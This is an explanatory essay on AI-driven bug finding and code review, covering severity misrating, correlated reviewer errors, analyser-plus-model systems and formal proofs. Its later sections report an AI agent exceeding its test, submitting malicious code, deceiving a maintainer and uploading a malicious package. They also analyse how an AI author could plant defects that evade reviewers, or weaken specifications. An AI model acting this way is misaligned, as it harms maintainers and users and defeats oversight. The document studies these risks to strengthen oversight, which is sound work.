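A reviewer can find a real defect and still misjudge how much it matters. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* compares Claude Mythos Preview's severity ratings for 27 findings with later ratings by independent scorers and the software's maintainers. All 27 findings had received official vulnerability numbers.

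| Severity | Mythos's rating | Later rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The model got 14 of the 27 severity ratings wrong, and 13 of those were too high. Only one of the eight flaws it rated "critical" deserved that rating. For instance, it rated a flaw in Temporal Server critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Source code often doesn't show who holds such credentials or how people deploy the software, so better code reading alone may not prevent these errors.

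Results were better in a larger sample. CyberScoop's *Anthropic* article reports that outside firms or Anthropic reviewed 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical in severity. Over 90% were real, and about 62% were both real and at least high in severity, so more than a quarter were real defects that deserved lower priority.

### More findings than people can check

Severity ratings matter because people cannot check every finding. By 22 May 2026, Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726 (90.8%). That rate may not apply to the other 21,119, because the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample. Help Net Security takes these figures from Echo, which sells software supply-chain security.

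At half an hour each, the unreviewed candidates would take one person about 10,560 hours to review, or nearly six years of work. Confirming and repairing a vulnerability usually takes much longer than half an hour. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by then, and only 97 fixes had reached the projects' code. Anthropic had confirmed more vulnerabilities by hand but had not passed them on, because neither its staff nor its partners had enough time to handle them. In November, most of the vulnerabilities it had disclosed still had no known patch, which suggests that much of the backlog has since moved to the maintainers.

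Low-quality reports lengthen the queue. The curl project closed its bug bounty programme, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities, after a stream of poor reports written with AI. AI-written patches also take up maintainers' time. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes a reviewer who stepped down because "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports Torvalds's view that the worst may be over for the kernel.

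One response is to have a second model check the first one's findings. This helps more if the two models make different mistakes.

### Do two reviewers miss the same defects?

Suppose two reviewers each find 53% of defects, close to Sashiko's score, so each misses 47%. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 0.47 × 0.47, or about 22%. If they always miss the same defects, the second reviewer adds nothing and 47% still get through. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for shared errors that also covers the cases in between:

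both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the reviewers' mistakes.

| Correlation (ρ) | Defects both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 22% |
| 0.26 | 29% |
| 0.36 | 31% |
| 1 (identical) | 47% |

The two middle values come from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open models on true-or-false claims and read each model's judgement from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Two models from the same family both accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With another way of reading the judgements, mixing families made the result slightly worse.

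Choosing a more accurate second reviewer can help more than choosing one from a different model family. In the example, if the correlation stays at 0.36 but the second reviewer's recall rises from 53% to 63%, the share that both miss falls from 31% to 26%. Switching families instead lowers it only to 29%.

More accurate models tend to share more mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The rate was higher for models from the same company, and higher still when both models were accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement on wrong answers in its test. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with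 90.5% for the best single model.

Adding more reviewers therefore brings quickly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

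The result cannot exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, no matter how many such models vote. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. Those people often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

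None of these four studies tested code review, where the evidence is thinner. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while a review by Opus and one by another company's model together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Song also discarded one set of Opus reviews because the records might not have been the model's unedited output, and could not verify the others.

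*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measured how often coding agents make the same mistakes when writing code. It repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people separately wrote the same missile-launch program, but used agents running models from several companies to write 48 versions. On a million test inputs, two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The human programmers had also made many mistakes in common.

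Redundancy still cut failures by about two thirds, from an average of 387 inputs for a single version to 131 for a majority vote of three. But a vote compares the programs' answers on each input, whereas a reviewer has to notice the mistake by reading or testing the code. If the reviewer misreads an ambiguous requirement the same way as the agent that wrote the code, it will miss the mistake. Sashiko's 53.6% may therefore overstate how many defects a model would find in code written by a similar model.

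### Do models prefer their own code?

A model that favoured its own code would be a poor reviewer of it, but there is only weak evidence that models do this. *Style, Not Self* (2026) describes a test in which models chose between two solutions without knowing which model had written each. The only clear case of self-preference was Claude Haiku against DeepSeek. Haiku chose its own solution 75.2% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek chose Haiku's about 64% of the time. Much of the difference came from a preference for documented code, and no significant preference remained once the researchers made the style uniform. DeepSeek preferred the other model's solution in every pairing.

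*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a reviewer can rewrite the code. The models wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, and a reviewer then revised each solution without running it.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
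| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions considerably when it reviewed them, so self-review can help. It made Claude's solutions worse, mostly by breaking correct programs. A reviewer from another company was the best choice for GPT-5.5's code and the worst for Claude's, which suggests that the reviewer's ability mattered more than its independence. A team that lets a weaker model rewrite a stronger model's code should at least rerun the tests before accepting the changes.

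## Do combinations of language models and formal tools do better than either?

Combinations often do better, but the results depend heavily on whether the model or the formal tool makes the final decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of removing false alarms from 200 warnings about Android's kernel drivers, 40 of which were real bugs. When the language model GPT-5.5 judged the warnings, it discarded between 11 and 18 of the real bugs. When GPT-5.5 only prepared the code and a static analyser judged the warnings, the system kept all 40 real bugs but removed fewer false alarms.

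A combination can also do worse than a model alone. RepoAudit, which confined a model to fixed steps, found far fewer known defects than an unconstrained agent using the same model.

### The analyser warns and the model judges

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BugLens, a system in which a language model reviews the warnings of an existing analyser. The model first ignores every check in the code and assumes that an attacker can set the suspicious value to anything. If no harm could follow even then, as with the kernel clock that programmers expect to wrap round, BugLens drops the warning. Otherwise the model traces the value back from the dangerous operation, lists the checks along the way, and works out when each one applies and what range of values it lets through. For example, if a check limits a value only when a `strict`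 setting is on, the model should notice that the check does nothing when the setting is off.

The analyser Suture raised 251 warnings about Android's drivers, of which 24 were real bugs. BugLens used the model o3-mini to filter these warnings, and kept all 24 real bugs and only 9 of the false alarms. This raised precision from about 10% to 72% and cost about ten cents per warning.

The detailed instructions made most of the difference. On a subset of 120 warnings with 22 real bugs, o3-mini discarded 18 of the bugs when the prompt simply asked whether each warning was right. It discarded 10 when BugLens split the task into steps, and none when the prompts also explained how to analyse conditions and checks. Other models did worse with the same full instructions:

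| Model | Real bugs discarded (of 22) | False alarms kept (of 98) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 9 |
| o1 | 3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 2 |

The zero for o3-mini probably makes the model look better than it is, because Li, Zhang and colleagues chose it as their main model for doing best on this task and designed the instructions after seeing where the analysis went wrong. Individual runs also discarded some real bugs, which BugLens recovered by taking a majority vote over several runs.

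Du and colleagues tested the same division of labour on Tencent's 433 warnings, 105 of which were real bugs. In the best method, static analysis collects the conditions along the path to the reported error, and a language model checks whether those conditions can all be true at once. Across four models, all now several generations old, this removed 94–98% of the false alarms but also 12–25% of the real bugs (13 to 26 of them).

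Whether this is a good trade depends on how many warnings the team would otherwise read. With Claude Opus 4, the filter would leave about 112 warnings, 92 of them real. A team that would otherwise read all 433 warnings would save between 50 and 110 hours, at Tencent's 10 to 20 minutes per warning, but miss 13 bugs. A team with time for only 112 warnings would find about 27 bugs by picking warnings at random, compared with 92 by using the filter. Sorting the warnings by the model's verdict, instead of deleting the ones it rejects, would help the second team just as much, and the first team would not lose any bugs.

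Deleting warnings also removes any guarantee the analyser offered. Even if the analyser is sound, an empty list after filtering means only that a model rejected every warning.

### The model writes a checker and the analyser runs it

*KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write new rules for an analyser instead of to judge the analyser's output. The system starts from an old Linux patch that fixed a bug. The model describes the mistake, plans how to detect it, and writes a checker for the Clang Static Analyzer, a widely used tool for C code.

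The kernel function `devm_kzalloc` reserves memory and returns a null pointer if it fails. One patch fixed a driver that used this pointer without testing it for null. From the patch, the model wrote a checker that marks every pointer the function returns, removes the mark when the code tests the pointer for null, and warns if the program uses a pointer that is still marked. The checker found three new bugs of the same kind.

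KNighter also uses the old patch to test the checker. It runs the checker on the affected files as they were before and after the repair, and accepts the checker only if the repaired version produces fewer warnings than the faulty one, and fewer than 50 in total. This rule rejects checkers that flag the same lines in both versions and checkers that flag nothing.

KNighter then scans the whole kernel. If a checker raises 20 or more warnings, a model examines five of them. If more than one looks false, the system revises the checker and repeats the patch test. For example, an early version of the `devm_kzalloc` checker did not recognise a null test written with the kernel's `unlikely` macro, but the revised version did.

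KNighter produced a checker that passed the patch test for 39 of 61 patches, and 37 of those checkers also passed the second stage. Sixteen of the 37 reported nothing. The other 21 produced 90 reports that a model accepted as bugs, and people confirmed 61 of these reports (68%). KNighter's checkers, including some made from further patches, have found 92 new bugs in Linux that had been there for an average of 4.3 years. Developers have confirmed 77 of the bugs, and 30 have official vulnerability numbers.

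Smatch, an analyser that experts wrote for the kernel, reported 4,840 errors and warnings on the same code, but none of the bugs that KNighter had found. It had no rule that `devm_kzalloc` can return null. CodeQL had missed most memory leaks for a similar reason. KNighter supplies such facts automatically, for about 24 cents per patch.

A finished KNighter checker is an ordinary program, on average 126 lines long. Anyone can read it, correct it and run it on every later version of the kernel without a model. It gives the same warnings each time for the same code, and a misleading comment in the code cannot influence it. These are better arguments for KNighter than cost. Yang and colleagues argue that having a model read the kernel's 30 million lines directly would be prohibitively expensive, potentially hundreds of dollars per scan, but that argument has weakened because Anthropic spent nearly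 $20,000 on its OpenBSD search.

The patch test shows only that the checker can tell one bug from its repair. The checker may still miss similar bugs, and the Clang analyser is not sound. A model also filtered the reports before people read them. When the researchers tested this filter on 79 reports, it kept all 7 real bugs, but 7 is too few to establish much. A filter that discarded a quarter of real bugs would still keep all 7 about 13% of the time.

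KNighter has been less effective on concurrency bugs. It produced a checker that passed the patch test for three of the five concurrency patches, but only 4 of the 92 new bugs were concurrency defects, while 54 involved null pointers. Yang and colleagues report that precise checkers for locking were difficult for models to write, because the checker has to track the state of several threads.

### The model states a property and a test tries to break it

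Maaz and colleagues built an agent that infers what a Python function should do and then searches for inputs on which the function does something else. Running on Claude Opus 4.1, it examined 100 packages and wrote 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed a sample of 50 and judged 56% to be valid, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. They judged 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the developers. The share of valid reports among all 984 is probably somewhat lower, because the sample excluded the fifth that the model itself had scored lowest. Of the 21 reports with the highest scores, 18 were valid.

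In one case, the agent inferred that joining the chunks returned by a function that splits a dictionary, a table of names and values, should give the original dictionary. Its test showed that the function kept returning the first chunk, and the developers accepted a fix. In another case, the agent inferred that a function for the date of Easter should always return a Sunday. Its test found dates that were not Sundays, but the maintainers replied that this was intended because the function also supports the older Julian calendar.

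Both tests gave correct information about what the program does. A failing test therefore provides a concrete input that anyone can try, as a fuzzer's crash does, but it cannot show that the inferred property was right. People also find it hard to judge whether a property is right, and the two researchers who graded the sample often disagreed before they discussed it. If no test fails, that does not guarantee that the property holds, because the tests cover only some inputs. At about $10 per valid bug, though, the method is cheap enough for many projects to try.

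CODE-AUGUR divides the work in a similar way, turning an agent's reasons for judging code secure into assertions that a fuzzer tries to violate. When BugLens dismisses a warning, it leaves a prose explanation that a person has to assess, whereas CODE-AUGUR leaves an assertion that can fail later, as the one in gpsd did when repairs proved incomplete.

A fuzzer may miss the input that breaks an assertion, so an assertion that has never failed is still unproven. But if the developers leave it switched on in the finished program, the program will stop at that point instead of continuing with a value that breaks the rule, even on untested inputs. An unexpected stop is a problem for a server, though usually a smaller one than corrupted memory.

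### Getting two threads to the same data

Tests of concurrent code have to make two threads access the same memory, and general agents are not very good at this. *ConCovUp* describes a system that uses static analysis to list pairs of places in the code where two threads could access the same variable, with at least one of them writing to it. A model then works backwards from each place to find inputs that lead there, and writes a test that runs both threads. The system checks which pairs the test reached and sends the failures back to the model for up to three rounds.

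One example is a table that grows when it becomes full. A test for a conflict over its size needs one thread to insert a new key, which makes the table grow, while another inserts a key that is already there, which only reads the size. A constraint solver has difficulty finding suitable keys because the table scrambles each key with a hash function before storing it. The language model can infer from the purpose of the code that one key must be new and the other already in the table.

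On nine C and C++ libraries with about a million lines in total, the system reached 68.1% of the pairs on average, compared with 36.6% for Claude Code alone. Giving the model the list of pairs helped only a little by itself. Most of the gain came from also tracing the paths and using the feedback. The system's average also varied with the model, from 68.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 55.9% with GPT-5.4 and 28.1% with Kimi K2.5.

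A test can reach a pair of accesses without exposing a defect, because the pair counts as reached if both accesses happen during the run, however far apart. In the bank example, if thread A finishes its withdrawal before thread B starts, the test reaches every pair of accesses to the balance and the account still ends at the correct 40. Developers therefore need to run these tests with a race detector or a tool that varies the order of the threads. The coverage figure records what the tests did, so it gives no information about orderings that never occurred. It may also stay below 100%, because static analysis may list pairs that no run can reach.

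### The model sets up the problem and the analyser decides

Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that models should not judge program behaviour when an analyser can do it, because confirming a bug and dismissing a warning require different evidence. One run that triggers the error confirms a bug, and a model can supply an input for anyone to try. Dismissing a warning means claiming that no run can trigger the error, and a plausible explanation does not prove that. Three of these researchers previously worked on BugLens, so they are partly criticising their own approach.

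A sound analyser can rule out an error in every run, but the kernel is too large for a precise one to analyse as a whole. Evident therefore has a language model write a harness for each warning, which is a small C program that sets up the objects a driver expects and then calls the relevant kernel code. Frama-C/Eva, a sound analyser based on abstract interpretation, then checks whether the reported error can occur in the harness. Evident removes the warning only if Eva rules the error out.

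The following simplified code from an audio driver shows how a model's judgement can fail. The array `items` has 16 elements, numbered 0 to 15, and `v` is a 64-bit number that comes from the user:

```
if (v > 16) return ERROR;
int n = v;
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++) { items[i] = ...; }
```

The first line seems to limit `n` to 16, and both a model-based filter and human reviewers had dismissed the warning. But `v` can be negative. If `v` is 17 − 2³², it passes the check because it is below 16. `n` keeps only the lowest 32 bits of `v`, so it becomes 17 and the loop writes to `items[16]`, just past the end of the array.

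A model could build the same mistake into the harness. It might restrict `v` to the range 0 to 16, because drivers normally receive such values. Eva would then correctly prove that the harness is safe, and Evident would discard a real bug. Evident therefore checks each harness in three ways:

- Every number that the harness supplies must still cover the full range of its type when the kernel code starts.
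- Eva must reach the operation that the warning is about.
- Eva must not miss a step in the reported flow of data and yet reach a later one.

If a harness fails a check, the model tries to repair it. If it cannot, Evident keeps the warning.

The researchers used GPT-5.5 to compare Evident with other methods and with versions of itself that lacked some of these safeguards:

| Method | Final decision by | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs removed (of 40) |
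|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Model | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid discarding real bugs | Model | 123 | 11 |
| BugLens | Model | 127 | 14 |
| Evident | Eva | 102 | 0 |
| Evident, with the model judging Eva's results | Model | 98 | 4 |
| Evident, no checks, full ranges required | Eva | 99 | 1 |
| Evident, no checks, model chooses the ranges | Eva | 116 | 9 |

When GPT-5.5 was given Eva's results and judged the same harnesses, it removed fewer false alarms than Eva and also discarded four real bugs. In three cases it reasoned wrongly about how C handles integers, and in the fourth it overruled a correct alarm from Eva. Stronger models have come out since and might discard fewer bugs, but even a better explanation from a model would not prove that an alarm is false.

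BugLens is more accurate overall, at 76.5% against Evident's 71%, but this measure gives a missed bug the same weight as a false alarm. Evident leaves 98 warnings for people to read, and BugLens leaves 59. Reading the other 39 would take 6.5 to 13 hours at Tencent's rate, and 14 of them are real bugs, which seems well worth the time for kernel code.

BugLens did much worse here than in its original evaluation, partly because the researchers turned off its assessment of security impact and counted any error that could occur as real. Some of the 14 discarded bugs may therefore be harmless. The comparison with Evident is still fair because the same criterion applied to both systems.

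Evident also kept all 40 real bugs with three other models, whereas the number of real bugs that BugLens discards depends heavily on the model. With the weakest, GPT-5.4 mini, Evident removed only 78 false alarms, mainly because the model often failed to build an acceptable harness.

Evident lost none of the 40 real bugs, but with so small a sample its true loss rate could still be as high as about 7%, and 39 of the bugs came from the same analyser. The result is also less certain because the researchers developed their checks on these 200 warnings, although they used harnesses from a different model. Evident left 58 false alarms in place. Eva was not precise enough in 22 of those cases, and in 21 it relied on simplified versions of functions that left out relevant limits.

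These results are consistent with Anthropic's experiment on logic bugs, where symbolic execution helped a model little, because Eva has an easier task. The tools in that experiment had to find an input that produced a wrong answer somewhere in a whole program. When Eva is used, the original warning already identifies the line and the kind of error. Evident also costs only about 50 cents and takes about ten minutes per warning.

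The final proof is about the harness. The checks catch common ways in which a harness can leave out part of the real program's behaviour, but they do not prove that it leaves out nothing. Evident also relies on hand-written models of some kernel functions. Li, Zhou and colleagues assume that the model is trying to build a faithful harness and will not deliberately try to get past the checks. That assumption would be risky if the model had also written the driver and had a reason to hide a defect in it. Proofs about a compiled program, like those that Claude wrote for the 123 libraries, do not depend on a separate harness, so they avoid the risk that it leaves out some of the program's behaviour, but an agent can take days to complete one.

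## Should oversight of AI-written code rely on proofs or on AI reviewers?

When people can state exactly what code must never do, a proof is the better safeguard, because it holds even if the code's author meant to cause harm. AI reviewers can cover much more code and can notice problems that nobody thought to specify. But most of the evidence that they work comes from accidental mistakes rather than deliberate harm, and a review that finds no problems doesn't guarantee that there are none.

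The choice has become urgent because AI now writes most of the code at some companies. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. If one model writes the specification, writes the code and reviews it, a single misunderstanding can go undetected at every stage.

### The case for proofs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful computers run only code that comes with a proof of safety. They build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula put forward in a 1998 thesis. The program's developer, which may be an AI, sends a proof with the program. The receiving machine checks the proof against a specification and runs the program only if every step is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro would build this check into hardware, so that a data centre's processors could not run unproved code.

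A proof check gives the same result whoever wrote the code. An AI that wanted to cause harm would need a valid proof just as a well-meaning one would. In their words, "Even the most powerful AGI can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem", where AGI means AI that matches people at most tasks. That claim is slightly too strong in practice, as the two bugs in Lean's kernel showed.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) extend the idea from code to whole AI systems. Their guarantee needs a specification, a verifier and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1, fuzzing at levels 4 and 5, and formal proof at level 9. At level 10, people can also read the proof, but Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 enough for formal proofs because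 people can instead read the proof checker, which may be only a few hundred lines long. Their list doesn't include AI review, which would probably rank near the bottom because it puts no upper limit on the chance that a defect remains.

They object to testing mainly because an adversary may be better than the testers at finding inputs that cause harm. They make this point about AI systems, but it applies equally to ordinary programs.

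More recent advocates add that proofs have become practical. Anthropic argues that AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that the standard defences no longer suffice. zoep would have a model write each program with its proof, then compile the program with a verified compiler. The user would have to trust the specification and the proof checker, but not the model.

### The case for AI reviewers

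Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) also write, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, that nobody can assume code-generating systems are trustworthy or correct. In response, they trained a version of Codex, the company's coding model, to review code. It reviews every pull request, or proposed change, inside OpenAI, and outside developers can use it too. It needs no specification, so it can work on code as it is.

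Trębacz and colleagues argue that defences often fail because people find them impractical and stop using them. They therefore accept somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms. The reviewer should report a suspected bug only if this sum is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would cause 20 hours of work later, checking a report takes half an hour, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another hour, through distraction and lost trust. If the reviewer is 10% sure of a bug, reporting it saves an expected 2 − 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 hours, so it should report it. At 5%, the expected saving is 1 − 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45 hours, so it should not.

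They also argue that checking code can take less computing than writing it. A model may have to explore many possibilities to write a correct change, but a reviewer needs only one good counterexample to reject a wrong one. In their tests, the reviewer found a large share of known serious issues with a small fraction of the computing used by the model that wrote the code.

Developers seem to find the reviews useful. They change their code after 52.7% of the comments, and over 80% of their reactions to comments are positive. These figures measure how well developers receive the comments, which is closer to precision than to recall. A reviewer that found only one defect in ten but described it well could get the same scores. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer accepted changes later need repairs, which would be better evidence of recall, but they give no number.

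They describe the reviewer as one layer of defence alongside testing and the monitoring of what models do. They call over-reliance on it a serious risk, because teams could start to treat a clean review as proof of safety.

### Would an AI put defects in on purpose?

Existing benchmarks would be a fair guide to how well reviewers perform if AI systems made only honest mistakes, but an incident in July 2026 shows that not all of their harmful actions are honest mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running 122 trials of a security challenge on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 trials in which an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test.

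In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and tried to deceive a maintainer into approving it, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that several cases came close and that preventing harm depended on people being vigilant.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 trials (21%). The trials were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had switched off safeguards and allowed internet access, and in some trials a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge legitimately. In other trials, the agent had what it needed to solve the challenge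 and still went beyond the task.

Anthropic describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python users install software. Anthropic's investigation found two recurring problems: the model tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions while narrowly pursuing a task.

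Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. Models from other companies behaved similarly. A reviewer that reads a model's explanation of its code change may likewise be reading a bad justification, which a proof checker would ignore.

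The evidence shows that a model can write malicious code on its own initiative and submit it to people who did not ask for it. It does not show that models hide defects in code their own users request, or how often this happens in ordinary programming. But code review has to work even in rare bad cases. In October, AISI (2026) similarly concluded that its own test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

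### Accidental and deliberate defects

A reviewer's recall on accidental defects is an average over mistakes that nobody chose. A deliberate author can choose. The Linux reviewer Sashiko found 53.6% of the accidental bugs in its test. Suppose an author has ten possible places for a defect, the reviewer would catch each with an independent probability of 53.6%, and the author knows which ones it would miss. The chance that the reviewer would miss at least one is

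1 − 0.536¹⁰ ≈ 99.8%

so the author would almost always have a safe choice. Real authors know less than this, but a model that reviews its own company's code may be fairly good at predicting what a copy of itself will notice.

An author that cannot predict what the reviewer will catch is in a much worse position. If it plants ten defects, the chance that all of them get through is 0.464¹⁰, or about 0.05%. Catching one deliberate defect could also lead people to search everything else the model had written, which makes it more valuable than catching an accidental bug. That benefit depends on somebody recognising the defect as deliberate, and many could pass for ordinary mistakes.

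Under OpenAI's rule for reporting bugs, even weak suspicions of sabotage can be worth reporting. If a planted defect would cause a loss of 2,000 hours instead of 20, reporting a suspicion with a 1% chance of being right is worth 20 − 0.5 − 0.99 = 18.5 hours. It is therefore sensible for a reviewer to leave out weak suspicions for most code, but not for code that protects secrets. Trębacz and colleagues let developers adjust how readily the reviewer reports suspicions for each project or package, so a company could ask for more warnings where sabotage would do the most damage.

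A proof covers rare inputs and, if its model of the program includes threads, rare thread orderings, so an author gains nothing by hiding a defect in them. Success against accidental defects therefore carries over to deliberate ones, but only for the property in the specification. An author who wanted to cause harm would have to look for a rule that nobody had stated, a part of the program without a proof, or a fault in the checker. Most accidental failures of verified software have also occurred in these places.

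### Can people specify the harms that matter?

Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. The rule is easy to write and would be well worth proving, but it covers only part of what people usually mean by unauthorised access. It would not stop a thief with a stolen password or a former employee whose account nobody closed, because both have valid credentials.

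Other harms are much harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. A simpler substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, might work well until a capable system started to optimise against it.

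The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes this objection about biology, arguing that proving DNA harmless would take knowledge far beyond current science, since biologists do not know what much of our genetic material does. Dalrymple and colleagues propose something narrower, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking an order against a list does not require simulating the human body, but it offers no protection against pathogens missing from the list.

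The same trade-off exists for software. A team can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but not that it never harms anything. For instance, a program might send ordinary requests that happen to crash another company's database. To rule that out, the proof would need a model of the database, including bugs that its own developers have not found. Tegmark and Omohundro would instead put much of the effort into proving that critical systems withstand whatever a hostile AI sends them. That task is better defined, but every system remains exposed until its proof is complete.

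A narrow rule is still useful against many of the harms that worry security teams. People can specify who may read a file, which data may leave a network, and that a faster version of a function must return the same answers as the old one. They can't yet specify that a program for ranking job applicants must be fair, or that the analysis of an experiment must not be misleading. An AI reviewer can comment on such questions, though its comments are only opinions.

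The talk favours using AI to develop formally verified software but denies that this could replace work on the safety of general AI systems. The case for proving an access-control module correct doesn't depend on verification replacing that work.

### Is the reviewer independent of the author?

OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the model could learn to game or avoid its own checks, and that they have no clean way to measure this. Instead they compare how developers respond to the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments lead to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests by people. They conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on the model's own code.

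This comparison cannot detect blind spots that Codex and the reviewer share. Suppose Codex introduces 100 defects and the reviewer overlooks 60 of them because it misreads the requirements in the same way as Codex did. The comments on the other 40 would be as useful as ever, and developers would act on them just as often, so the 60 missed defects would not affect the figures.

A second test by Trębacz and colleagues gives some cause for concern. They measured how many known issues the reviewer found with different amounts of computing. It found consistently fewer in code by Codex than in code by people, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as they reduced the computing. The two sets of issues may differ in difficulty, so this does not prove that the model overlooks its own mistakes. But an earlier review model had raised all the known issues, which people then confirmed, so the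 test excludes any defect that the earlier model missed. Those are the defects where shared blind spots would appear.

A reviewer from another company would reduce the problem but not remove it, because models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Proofs have a clear advantage because one model can write both the program and the proof without weakening the result. A company then needs independent judgement about the specification instead of about every line of code.

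### Who checks the specification if an AI wrote it?

Tegmark and Omohundro describe four steps in producing proof-carrying code: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and writing the proof. They want people to keep control of writing the specification, with help from AI.

That control is easy to lose by accident. zoep warns that models can silently weaken the statement of a theorem to make it easier to prove. The checker will then accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Theorem prevents this in its translation project, where software generates the statements and a grader rejects any proof that proves a different statement or relies on extra assumptions. A team that writes its own specifications can do the same by finalizing the text before the agent starts and checking afterwards that it has not changed.

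When the model also chooses the specification, formal analysis can find bugs but can't guarantee that the code is correct. Tolmach and Klaus discuss a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe one of the company's software kits in formal languages such as Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions. Developers can judge each fix separately, so it doesn't matter much who wrote the specification. But Tolmach and Klaus point out that such a run doesn't establish whether the code is correct, because it verifies only the model's own description of the code and its own idea of what the code should do.

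AI can still help people check a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could generate cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. In the bank example, a rule that the balance never falls below zero allows the run that ends at 70, while a rule that every withdrawal reduces the balance by the right amount forbids it. Anyone can see that 70 is wrong without reading formal logic. This method works only if at least one candidate contains the right rule. If a model wrote both candidates and left the same rule out of both, no case would reveal the omission.

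### Keeping up with the code

By October 2025, OpenAI's AI reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. If people spent half an hour on each, reviewing 100,000 a day would take 6,250 people working eight hours each. At this scale, code that AI doesn't review would often realistically go unreviewed. In the talk version of *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz uses the term "oh no zone" for when AI writes code faster than people can verify it.

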